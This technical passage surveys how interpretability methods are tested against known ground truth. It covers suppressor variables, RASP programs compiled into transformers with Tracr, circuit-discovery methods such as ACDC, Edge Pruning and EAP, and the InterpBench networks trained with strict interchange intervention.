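Statisticians call a channel like $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives how several popular attribution methods score a suppressor in a two-variable problem with a known formula for the optimal classifier. The gradient, the loss in accuracy from deleting the variable and the loss in accuracy from shuffling it were all nonzero for the suppressor whenever the noise in the two variables was correlated. The covariance pattern of Haufe and colleagues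 gave it a score of zero. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found experimentally that many common methods do poorly on such data.

Whether these scores are errors depends on what they are meant to measure. Under Wilming and colleagues' definition, a variable can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and by that standard the methods fail. But the decoder $x_1 - x_2$ does depend on $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0 to $\mathrm{Var}(d)$, and shuffling it raises the error to $2\,\mathrm{Var}(d)$. As a description of the decoder's mechanism, a large weight on $x_2$ is correct, and the corrected pattern, which leaves out $x_2$, would be misleading.

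The distinction matters in practice when the variable is a protected attribute such as a person's sex. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a high score for such an attribute doesn't prove that a model uses it for prediction, since the model may only be removing the attribute's influence from other variables. Even then, the model uses the attribute in the mechanical sense, because changing it would change the output. An auditor who sees only the score can't tell whether the model is discriminating by sex or correcting for it.

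## Transformers compiled from written programs

Unlike the microprocessor, a compiled transformer is a neural network, and its mechanism is just as fully documented by the program from which its weights were compiled.

### RASP, a language for transformers

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program works on sequences that have one value per token position. It starts with two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new ones with a few operations.

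*Elementwise* operations apply a function at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, `tokens == "x"` gives 1 wherever the token is "x" and 0 elsewhere.

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a yes-or-no condition. It returns a square table $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is 1 if the condition holds between the key at position $j$ and the query at position $i$, and 0 otherwise. The table corresponds to the pattern of weights in an attention head.

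`aggregate` takes such a table and a sequence $v$, and averages $v$ over the selected positions:

$$\text{out}_i = \frac{\sum_j S_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j S_{ij}} .$$

This corresponds to the step where an attention head averages the values. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts the selected positions in each row.

The language has the same restrictions as the architecture. Only `aggregate` can move information between positions. A program can't contain a loop whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

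The standard example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the table `prevs` selects that position and all earlier ones. The averages are therefore 1/1 = 1, (1+0)/2 = 1/2, (1+0+0)/3 = 1/3 and (1+0+0+1)/4 = 1/2.

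### How Tracr produces the weights

RASP was at first mainly a tool for reasoning about what transformers can compute. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformer weights. It has six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph with a node for each operation.
2. Work out which values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are.
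3. Translate each node into a block. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables or approximate a numerical function piece by piece. Each `select` and `aggregate` pair becomes an attention head.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Build the residual stream by giving each variable dimensions of its own, which no other variable ever uses.
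6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled counting program has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, encoding the token, its position, a marker for the start of the sequence, and a constant 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Transformer layers alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, so the compiler adds two layers that do nothing.

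| Component | What it computes | Values written at "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | tokens and positions | the input |
| Attention 1 | nothing | none |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | `prevs` and `frac_prevs` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | nothing | none |

An attention head can't produce a table of exact zeros and ones, because it passes its scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. Tracr gets very close by making the scores extreme. Selected positions score 100, unselected positions 0, and the start marker 50. At the "c" in "x a c x", three positions are selected and one is not, so each selected position gets the weight

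$$\frac{e^{100}}{3e^{100} + e^{50} + e^{0}} \approx \frac{1}{3}.$$

When a program selects nothing at some position, the attention weights there must still sum to 1, and the start marker receives nearly all of the weight.

### Recovering the circuits with ACDC

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* tested its ACDC algorithm on two Tracr networks. One was the counting program, whose circuit has 10 edges, and the other reverses a list and has 15. Let $G$ be the full network, $H$ the circuit so far, which begins as a copy of $G$, and $H'$ the same circuit with one more edge ablated. As ACDC works backwards from the output, it deletes that edge for good if

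$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H') - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The threshold $\tau$ limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage, so many small losses can add up. The Tracr networks output lists of numbers rather than probabilities, so the experimenters used the distance between the two lists instead.

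When the search runs on the counting network with zeros as replacement values, it can remove every edge into the output except the one from the second attention layer, because the output depends only on `frac_prevs`, which only that layer writes. The attention head in that layer uses the positions for its queries and keys and `is_x` for its values, so the search keeps its edges from the embedding and MLP 1. MLP 1 takes the tokens as input, so its edge from the embedding also stays. The search removes the two idle layers.

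The experimenters also tried replacement values from a different input, which is the usual choice for language models. The table `prevs` depends only on positions, which are the same in any two inputs, so replacing its values this way changes nothing and ACDC deletes edges that the program needs. The experimenters avoided this by scrambling the position information in the second input.

They compared ACDC with two older techniques that they had adapted. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns by gradient descent which components to keep (the adapted version trains no probe, despite the name). Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient-based score that is the same as attribution patching apart from the sign. The scores are edge AUROCs, which the experimenters computed as areas under a curve:

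| Method and replacement value | Fraction of "x" | List reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, other input | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| ACDC, zero | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SP, other input | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| SP, zero | 0.829 | 0.801 |
| HISP, other input | 0.679 | 0.577 |
| HISP, zero | 0.679 | 0.577 |

A score of 0.200 is probably no worse than guessing, because of how the experimenters drew each curve. They plotted the circuits they found at different settings and joined neighbouring points by the lowest possible path. A method that only ever returned the empty circuit and the complete network would therefore score 0 rather than 0.5.

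When activations were replaced with zeros, ACDC found both circuits perfectly "at any threshold" above zero. That presumably means any threshold in the range tried, since a large enough one would delete everything. The result also shows that the problem was easy, because if even a tiny threshold gives the right circuit, the edges outside it must have had practically no effect on the output. In trained networks, most edges have some small effect, and the circuit ACDC finds depends largely on the threshold.

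### Edge Pruning on the same two programs

ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is slow and ignores how they interact. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, optimise all the edges together. They leave the network's weights alone and give each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ an adjustable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$ then computes

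$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\big]\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the component's usual function, $y_j$ is the normal activation and $\tilde y_j$ the replacement. At $z_{ji} = 1$ the edge is intact, and at 0 it is fully ablated. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to keep the output close to the full network's, while a penalty pushes as many as possible towards 0. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1.

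Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, again with zero ablation. List reversal took some tuning because it was easy to set the penalty too weak or too strong. Bhaskar and colleagues solved this by training for 6,000 steps, instead of the 720 they had used for the counting program, and changing several other settings. Such tuning is reasonable when the right circuit is available for comparison, but on an unfamiliar network nobody could tell directly whether a sparse result was correct or an overly strong penalty had removed a few true edges.

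The method's results were less conclusive on GPT-2. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it from 12 random starting points on each of three language tasks. The resulting circuits were about equally sparse and equally faithful, but any two typically shared only 50 to 70% of the edges that appeared in either. Some edges may be interchangeable, in which case there is no single correct circuit. They also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

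### Finding enough test cases

Two programs with 25 edges in total are a small basis for judging a method. Writing more programs is slow because RASP requires programmers to express familiar algorithms in unfamiliar ways. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs, some written by language models, along with their compiled weights. Most programs have around six RASP operations, but the longest has 43. The largest networks have 2.7 million parameters.

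Each generated program had to run, agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator, and compile to a transformer that gave the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. GPT-4-turbo was given 20 worked examples and up to five attempts at each program. It succeeded on 57 of 101 test programs, mostly easy ones, though it solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. When Thurnherr and Scheurer weighted each program by its number of RASP operations, the score was only 0.29 out of 1. They wrote the missing programs themselves.

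This obstacle has largely disappeared. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents write transformer weights directly in code, with no compiler and no training. On 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting, multiplication and edit distance, all 26 runs with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 unseen examples. The agents mostly translated textbook algorithms into weights. One network computes the greatest common divisor by repeating a block of three ReLU units 1,000 times, each time replacing the pair $(A, B)$ with $(|A-B|, \min(A,B))$.

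Mehta and colleagues wanted readable models for science, but their networks could also serve as test cases for interpretability methods. Their ground truth is less secure than Tracr's because an agent's account of the weights it wrote could be wrong, whereas a compiler converts a program by fixed rules. To check the accounts, the researchers had a model describe each network in at most 200 words, then gave only the description and the task to a fresh session, which rebuilt the network. Every rebuilt algorithmic network was 100% accurate, but this alone proves little because a capable agent can solve these tasks without a description. The sizes are better evidence that the descriptions conveyed much of the design. Rebuilt networks had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks built without a description.

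### Probes and comparisons between algorithms

ACDC and Edge Pruning are methods for finding circuits. Lindner and colleagues proposed using compiled networks to test probes as well, because the compiler records where each variable is in the network.

A linear probe trained to read whether the current token is "x" is already 100% accurate on the embedding, before MLP 1 has computed `is_x`, because the embedding has a separate dimension for each token. A researcher who assumed that the network computes the variable at the first layer where the probe is highly accurate would place the computation one layer too early. The program never uses the difference between "a" and "c", but a probe for the token "a" is also 100% accurate at every layer because nothing overwrites the input dimensions.

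A control task doesn't fix this. If each token type gets a random label, a linear probe can fit those labels perfectly too, because each token has its own dimension. Subtracting the control accuracy then leaves zero at every layer, including those where `is_x` has its own dimension.

The probe does better with the fraction itself. Before the second attention layer, the activations at a position carry only that position's token and number, so a probe can estimate the fraction better than chance but can't recover it exactly. After that layer, a probe can recover it exactly from a single dimension. In this network, probes correctly locate a variable that combines information from several positions, but not one that is a simple function of the current token.

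Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tested whether two networks run the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. The networks' task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six RASP programs for this task. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to find duplicates. They then made 100 variants of each compiled program with a technique from InterpBench, a set of transformers trained to implement a specified circuit.

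The method checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of a variant of the same network or to those of a second network. Closeness means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. If the first and second networks run the same algorithm, the variant and the second network should each be closer about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is near 1. If the variant is always closer, congruity is 0.

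Networks from the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the method distinguished the individual programs and detected that the sorting programs were related. This is a more demanding test than recovering edges, though it covers only one task. The method also compares only activations, so it could not distinguish the OR, AND and averaging versions of the three-unit network, whose hidden activations are identical.

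### What success on compiled weights is worth

Compiled weights differ from trained ones in ways that make almost any method look good. Most compiled weights are zero. Each variable has its own coordinates in the residual stream, so a researcher can often read the mechanism directly from the activations. Spare components do nothing, and no backup takes over when a component fails. Even a trivial procedure should find the right connections without running the network, by keeping an edge wherever the receiving component has nonzero weights on a coordinate that the sending component writes to.

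Trained networks lack these conveniences. They represent more features in the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, which is called *superposition*. Language models also raise the probability of some next words and lower that of others, which RASP cannot express. Lindner and colleagues therefore call tests on compiled models a "minimum bar".

Thurnherr and Scheurer explain the reasoning for such a minimum standard. A method that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, but a method that works on trained networks should also work on compiled ones, so failure on compiled networks would be informative even if success is not. Lazebnik's argument about the radio had the same premise.

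ACDC's own results cast doubt on this. The experimenters also ran it on three language tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out circuits by hand: indirect object identification, completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year (Greater-Than), and predicting argument names in the documentation of Python functions (Docstring). The better choice of replacement value was the reverse of the one on Tracr:

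| Task | ACDC, other input | ACDC, zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, list reversal | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Indirect object identification | 0.869 | 0.539 |

Someone who used the compiled networks to choose between the two would have picked zero ablation, which did worse on every language task. The circuits for those tasks come from human analysis and may be incomplete, so the last three rows are less reliable than the first two. But a plausible reason for the reversal is that the Tracr compiler usually uses zero to encode a variable that is absent or false, while zero has no such meaning in a trained network.

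Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, give more evidence against zero ablation outside compiled networks. They compared pairs of equally large circuits and counted how often the faithfulness score favoured the one that reproduced fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts. On ten InterpBench networks, this happened in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs when the score used replacement values from other inputs, and in 8.4 to 70.2% when it used zeros. The comparison somewhat favours values from other inputs, because the researchers also used them to measure how well each circuit reproduced the answers, but that alone is unlikely to explain rates of up to 70%.

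So when a method fails on a compiled network, researchers need to find the cause before counting the failure against the method. If ACDC fails because two inputs share the same position numbers, the problem is the choice of inputs, which a researcher can correct. A failure that remains after such corrections is more worrying.

### Compressing a compiled network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by forcing variables to share dimensions. They took a network with a $D$-dimensional residual stream and trained a $D \times d$ matrix $W$, with $d < D$, keeping the network's original weights fixed. Components write to the smaller stream through $W$ and read from it through $W^{\mathsf T}$, so a component that would have received the vector $x$ now receives $W W^{\mathsf T} x$. Since $W W^{\mathsf T}$ has rank at most $d$, it can't preserve every vector $x$,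 so some variables must be lost or mixed together. Training minimised the error in the final output plus the squared difference between the original and compressed networks' activations at every layer.

Compression reduced the counting network from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of accuracy. In an 8-dimensional version, the variables that matter (the token "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept their own dimensions, while the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared. The position numbers shared dimensions, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. Principal component analysis, a standard compression technique that keeps the directions with the most variation, did not preserve the important variables in this way.

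The second case went less well. Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts a list of distinct numbers by computing each number's target position and then moving the number there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction. The original used a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed network seemed to encode the position as the size of the value along a single dimension.

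That is probably a better design, and a trained network might well use it. But the compiler's record no longer described the network exactly, even though only one matrix had changed and the training penalised departures from the original at every layer. More freedom in training would make the weights more realistic but the ground truth less certain. Compression leaves the compiled components untouched, so it adds overlapping features but not the backup components or the partial, redundant contributions that complicate the analysis of language models.

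How much this matters depends on how closely trained networks resemble RASP programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote small trained transformers as equivalent RASP programs, then used interventions to find a small part of each program that was enough to do the task. They often found simple, readable programs in transformers that had learned to handle inputs longer than those in training. For such networks, a compiled program may be a fair model of the algorithm even though its weights look nothing like trained ones. This evidence comes from algorithmic and formal-language tasks that short programs can solve, and no short program is known for ordinary English.

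## Transformers trained to carry a specified circuit

Researchers have trained transformers from random weights while penalising any departure from a written program that specifies what each component should compute. The aim is to combine the known mechanism of a compiled transformer with the realistic weights that gradient descent produces. Such a network can serve as a test case only if it follows the program, which is harder to ensure than it looks.

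### Interchange intervention training

Geiger and colleagues call the training objective that they built from the IIA test *interchange intervention training* (IIT). Let $\mathcal{M}^H$ be the high-level model (the program) and $\mathcal{M}^L$ the low-level one (the transformer). Each variable $V$ of the program has a set of transformer components $\Pi(V)$ assigned to it. Write $\mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{M}, b, s, V)$ for a model's output on the base input $b$ when $V$ has the value it would take on the source input $s$. Training minimises

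$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{M}^H, b, s, V),\; \mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, \Pi(V))\Big),$$

where Loss is a standard measure of error, and only the transformer's weights change.

This objective never intervenes on components that have no variable assigned to them. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, explain the danger with a program that computes $3x + 2$ and a network of three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Call that node $A$ and the others $B$ and $C$. One network that fits their description is

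$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A + 2, \qquad C = 0, \qquad y = A + B + C,$$

in which $B$ does most of the work. Another is

$$A = 3x + 2, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x, \qquad y = A + B + C,$$

in which $B$ and $C$ cancel each other out. Both always give the right answer. Here is what happens when they run on $x = 1$ with one node's value copied from a run on $x = 4$:

| Node copied | Output if only $A$ mattered | $B$ helps $A$ | $B$ and $C$ cancel |
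|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $A$ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| $B$ | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| $C$ | 5 | 5 | 2 |

IIT tests only the row for $A$, where both networks behave perfectly. There would be good reason to report $B$ as part of the mechanism, but a benchmark that relied on the declared circuit would mark a method wrong for doing so.

### The strict version

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for components outside the circuit. Their *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT) picks a component $U$ that has no variable assigned to it, replaces its activation with the one from the source input, and penalises any departure from the correct output $y_b$ for the base input:

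$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathrm{Int}(\mathcal{M}^L, b, s, U)\big).$$

A further term, the behaviour loss, compares the output of ordinary runs with the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \sum_{b} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; \mathcal{M}^L(b)\big).$$

The original algorithm updates the weights after each of the three terms. Both $3x+2$ networks above now incur a penalty, because copying $B$ changes their output.

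Gupta and colleagues point out that the strict version still allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. If $A$ computes $3x$ and $C$ always outputs 2, copying $C$'s output from another input changes nothing, but removing $C$ would make the answer wrong.

Outside components can also back one another up, because the original algorithm replaces only one of them at a time. Suppose $A$ holds a yes-or-no value, three outside components each copy it, and the output is the majority of the three copies. Swapping $A$ has the right effect, and replacing a single copy never changes the output, so all three losses are zero even though the output depends entirely on components that are supposed to have no effect. In later models, Gupta and colleagues gave each outside component a one-half chance of being replaced, so that training often changed several at once and discouraged this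 kind of backup.

### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained with SIIT. The circuits for 85 of them come from RASP programs compiled with Tracr. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 are from TracrBench. The remaining transformer has a simplified circuit for indirect object identification, in which one component finds the repeated name, another passes it on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names.

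The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while Tracr usually produces one or two, so some heads are spare. Each head in the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The main evaluation uses 16 of the models based on programs. Gupta and colleagues trained them until they reached 100% on validation data in both intervention tests, which measure IIA and the share of experiments in which replacing a component outside the circuit leaves the output unchanged. This usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. Some of the 69 models added later fall just short of 100%.

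To test whether the strict penalty was necessary, the researchers trained the same networks without it. Many components outside the declared circuit then had large effects on the output. With the penalty, the effect of swapping any outside component was zero to two decimal places in 12 of the 16 networks, and the largest effect in the other four was 9%.

SIIT's weights also look much more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do. For the program that computes the fraction of "x", the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's weight histogram and that of an ordinarily trained network was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for SIIT. A histogram is a weak test, since shuffling all the weights would leave it unchanged. Gupta and colleagues also compared how accuracy fell as they ablated the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds. Across five tasks, the correlation with ordinarily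 trained networks was 0.57 for Tracr, 0.80 for SIIT and 0.86 for plain IIT. The strict penalty may make the networks slightly less realistic, though Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between SIIT and IIT too small to support a conclusion.

Each of these networks performs a single task, and training pushes everything outside the circuit towards being constant across inputs. A method could therefore do well on them just by detecting which components respond to the input. That would not be enough in a language model, where many components respond to any given prompt for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

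Many of the 86 models also share circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) found that 48 of them duplicate the circuits of eight others, at the level of detail the benchmark uses. Many of the programs apply one function to each number, such as squaring or cubing it, which takes only one MLP. They also found that one of the released models was defective. SIIT is unreliable too. When Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 more TracrBench programs, they got only eight usable networks, because 21 of the transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program didn't compile in time.

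Even so, these circuits are a better standard than those people have worked out by hand. Gupta and colleagues checked the well-known circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 by swapping each component's activation on 10,000 examples. Components in the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, and components outside it 0.9% of the time, but some outside had larger effects than some inside. These averages leave out the first MLP layer, which changed the output in 99.9% of cases. The original study did not examine that layer, and the circuit used to score ACDC doesn't include it.

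### Attribution patching on edges and subnetwork probing

The comparison on InterpBench covers five methods. ACDC tests edges one at a time, and the others use gradients to avoid this slow search.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

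$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\text{clean}} .$$

Here $x_u$ and $x'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted inputs, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the chosen measure of the model's output. The score estimates how much $\mathcal{L}$ would fall if the edge carried the corrupted value.

The integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, replaces the single gradient with an average over $m$ points between the corrupted and the clean activation:

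$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x'_u)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{x'_v + \frac{k}{m}(x_v - x'_v)} .$$

On the three-unit network, with $a = 1$ as the clean input and $a = 0$ as the corrupted one, EAP scores the two working edges at zero because the gradient at $a = 1$ is zero. EAP-IG scores each of them at about 0.5, as integrated gradients did.

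*Subnetwork probing* (SP) gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of its normal activation to keep. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to preserve the output while a penalty pushes them towards 0. A stronger penalty produces a smaller circuit. Edgewise SP does the same with a number for each edge, much like Edge Pruning.

SP on nodes selects components rather than edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as found whenever SP kept the components at both ends. This puts SP at a disadvantage. If the true circuit is a chain $A \to B \to C$ and SP correctly keeps all three components, the rule also counts the false edge $A \to C$ as found.

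### Results on 16 networks

Gupta and colleagues measured each method's edge AUROC on the 16 networks and compared the methods in pairs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. The effect size is the probability that ACDC's score on a randomly chosen network exceeds the other method's score on a randomly chosen network, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

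| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node SP | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and node SP, whereas the earlier comparison by ACDC's developers had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and SP. Part of ACDC's lead over node SP probably comes from the rule for converting nodes to edges, since edgewise SP came much closer to ACDC.

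The result for edgewise SP looks odd because an effect size of 0.54 means almost no difference between it and ACDC. The test Gupta and colleagues name treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, and with 16 scores per method it would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published p-value makes more sense if they compared the methods network by network. ACDC would then have been slightly better on most networks, which can be statistically significant without mattering much in practice.

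They also conclude from the p-value of 0.10 that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since 16 networks may be too few to reveal a modest difference, but the data give no good reason to prefer ACDC, which is slower.

To explain why EAP and SP did worse, Gupta and colleagues looked at the gradients in the trained networks and found them very small. They suspect this comes from training the networks until they scored 100% on both intervention tests. ACDC doesn't use gradients, so small gradients don't affect it.

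This is plausible but incomplete. Dividing every score by a thousand would not change the ranking of the edges, so it would not change the AUROC. Small gradients can lower a method's AUROC only if they distort the ranking. This could happen through a flat region like the one in the three-unit network, where true edges get the same zero score as false ones.

Another possible explanation is the output measure. Fourteen of the 16 tasks are classification tasks, for which the researchers ran EAP with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. Its gradient with respect to the logits is $p - y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. When the network is almost certain of the correct answer, the gradient is close to zero, and so is every edge's score. An edge's average score over many inputs then mostly reflects the few on which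 the network is unsure.

EAP-IG would partly avoid both problems because it also measures gradients away from the clean activations, where the network is less certain. EAP-IG and EAP used the same output measure, so the measure alone can't explain why EAP did so much worse. But ACDC and SP used a different one, so comparisons with them are harder to interpret.

### Learning to recognise circuits

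All five methods start from scratch on each new network. Tan and colleagues instead trained a model to recognise circuits, using examples whose circuits they already knew. Their approach, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses a graph neural network, which computes a vector for each item in a graph and repeatedly updates it with information from neighbouring items. In GCL, the items are the edges of a transformer's computation graph, and two edges are neighbours if one leads into the other. Each edge starts with six pieces of information: the activations of its source component on the clean and corrupted inputs, what the edge carries to its target on each input, and the gradient at each end. The network outputs a score for each edge.

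The exchange of information between edges is meant to capture effects that no edge has on its own. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of patching two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of patching both, their interaction is

$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2 .$$

In the three-unit network at $a = 1$, patching either working edge alone from $a = 0$ does not change the output, but patching both lowers it by 1, so $I = -1$. Tan and colleagues prove that, for small changes $d_1$ and $d_2$ to two edges that enter the same component, the interaction is approximately $d_1^{\mathsf T} Q\, d_2$, where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the component's input. The proof holds only for smooth functions, so it does not apply to the three-unit network.

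They trained GCL on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others, all but one of which came from InterpBench. They kept networks with matching programs or circuits on the same side of the split so that GCL would not be tested on circuits it had already seen. GCL reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946 on the held-out networks, with the middle half of the scores between 0.841 and 0.980. When they removed the exchange between edges, the median fell to 0.926. Each median varied by about 0.014 between random starting points, so this measure gives only modest evidence that the exchange helps.

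Tan and colleagues also reran the five earlier methods on the same 16 networks. They adapted another method, PGExplainer, which trains a small network for each transformer to choose edges that preserve its output and needs no known circuits. The main evaluation drew each AUROC curve from circuits of ten fixed sizes. By that measure EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by PGExplainer with 0.950 and GCL. When Tan and colleagues drew the curves from all available thresholds instead, the order changed:

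| Method | Median edge AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Node SP | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

Precision is the share of the selected edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true edges that the method selected. Both columns give medians for circuits no larger than the true one. (GCL's AUROC in this table comes from a slightly different version of the model than its precision and recall.)

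These figures are much less impressive than the AUROC scores because true circuits are small. In the median network, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit. Suppose a network has 260 edges, of which 15 are true, and a method ranks 15 false edges first, then the 15 true edges, then the remaining false ones. Each true edge outranks 230 of the 245 false edges, so the AUROC is $230/245 \approx 0.94$, but none of the top 15 edges are true. Even ACDC, which had the highest AUROC, found only a little more than half of the true edges when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit.

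Plain EAP did far better in the rerun than in the original comparison. Its mean AUROC was only 0.896, so it must have done badly on a few networks and well on most. The rerun used a different selection of networks, without the duplicates. It also used separate networks to decide whether to rank edges by signed score or absolute size, which can matter a great deal for a method that produces negative scores. Either change could account for the improvement, so the weakness of plain EAP is less certain than the original p-value suggests.

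### Whether the declared circuit is the real one

All these scores assume that the declared circuit is correct. Gupta and colleagues tested this by ablating each component of the 16 networks in three ways: by swapping in its activation from another input, as in training, by using its mean, and by using zero. The results for four of the networks show how much depends on this choice. The figures are the share of tests in which ablating a single component changed the output:

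| Task | Components | Swap | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | in circuit, median | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| | outside, highest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Fraction of "x" | in circuit, median | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| | outside, highest | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | in circuit, median | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| | outside, highest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
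| Alternating capitals | in circuit, median | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| | outside, highest | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Swap and mean ablations support the declared circuits. Under zero ablation, eight of the 16 networks had at least one component outside the circuit that changed the output in more than 1% of tests. In the spam detector, zero ablation makes the circuit's own components appear to do nothing and an outside component appear to matter, which is the opposite of what the declared circuit specifies.

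Constant contributions explain at least some of this. If an outside component always adds 2, swapping its output or replacing it with its mean leaves the 2 in place, while zero ablation removes it. Most of the outside components with large effects under zero ablation had small activations that varied little, which fits this explanation. Gupta and colleagues could not explain a few others, such as an MLP whose ablation changed 11% of the outputs in a network that counts words by length. A component that supplies a constant can be left out of the circuit if the goal is to explain how the output varies with the input, but it has to be included if the goal is to remove the unused parts of the network.

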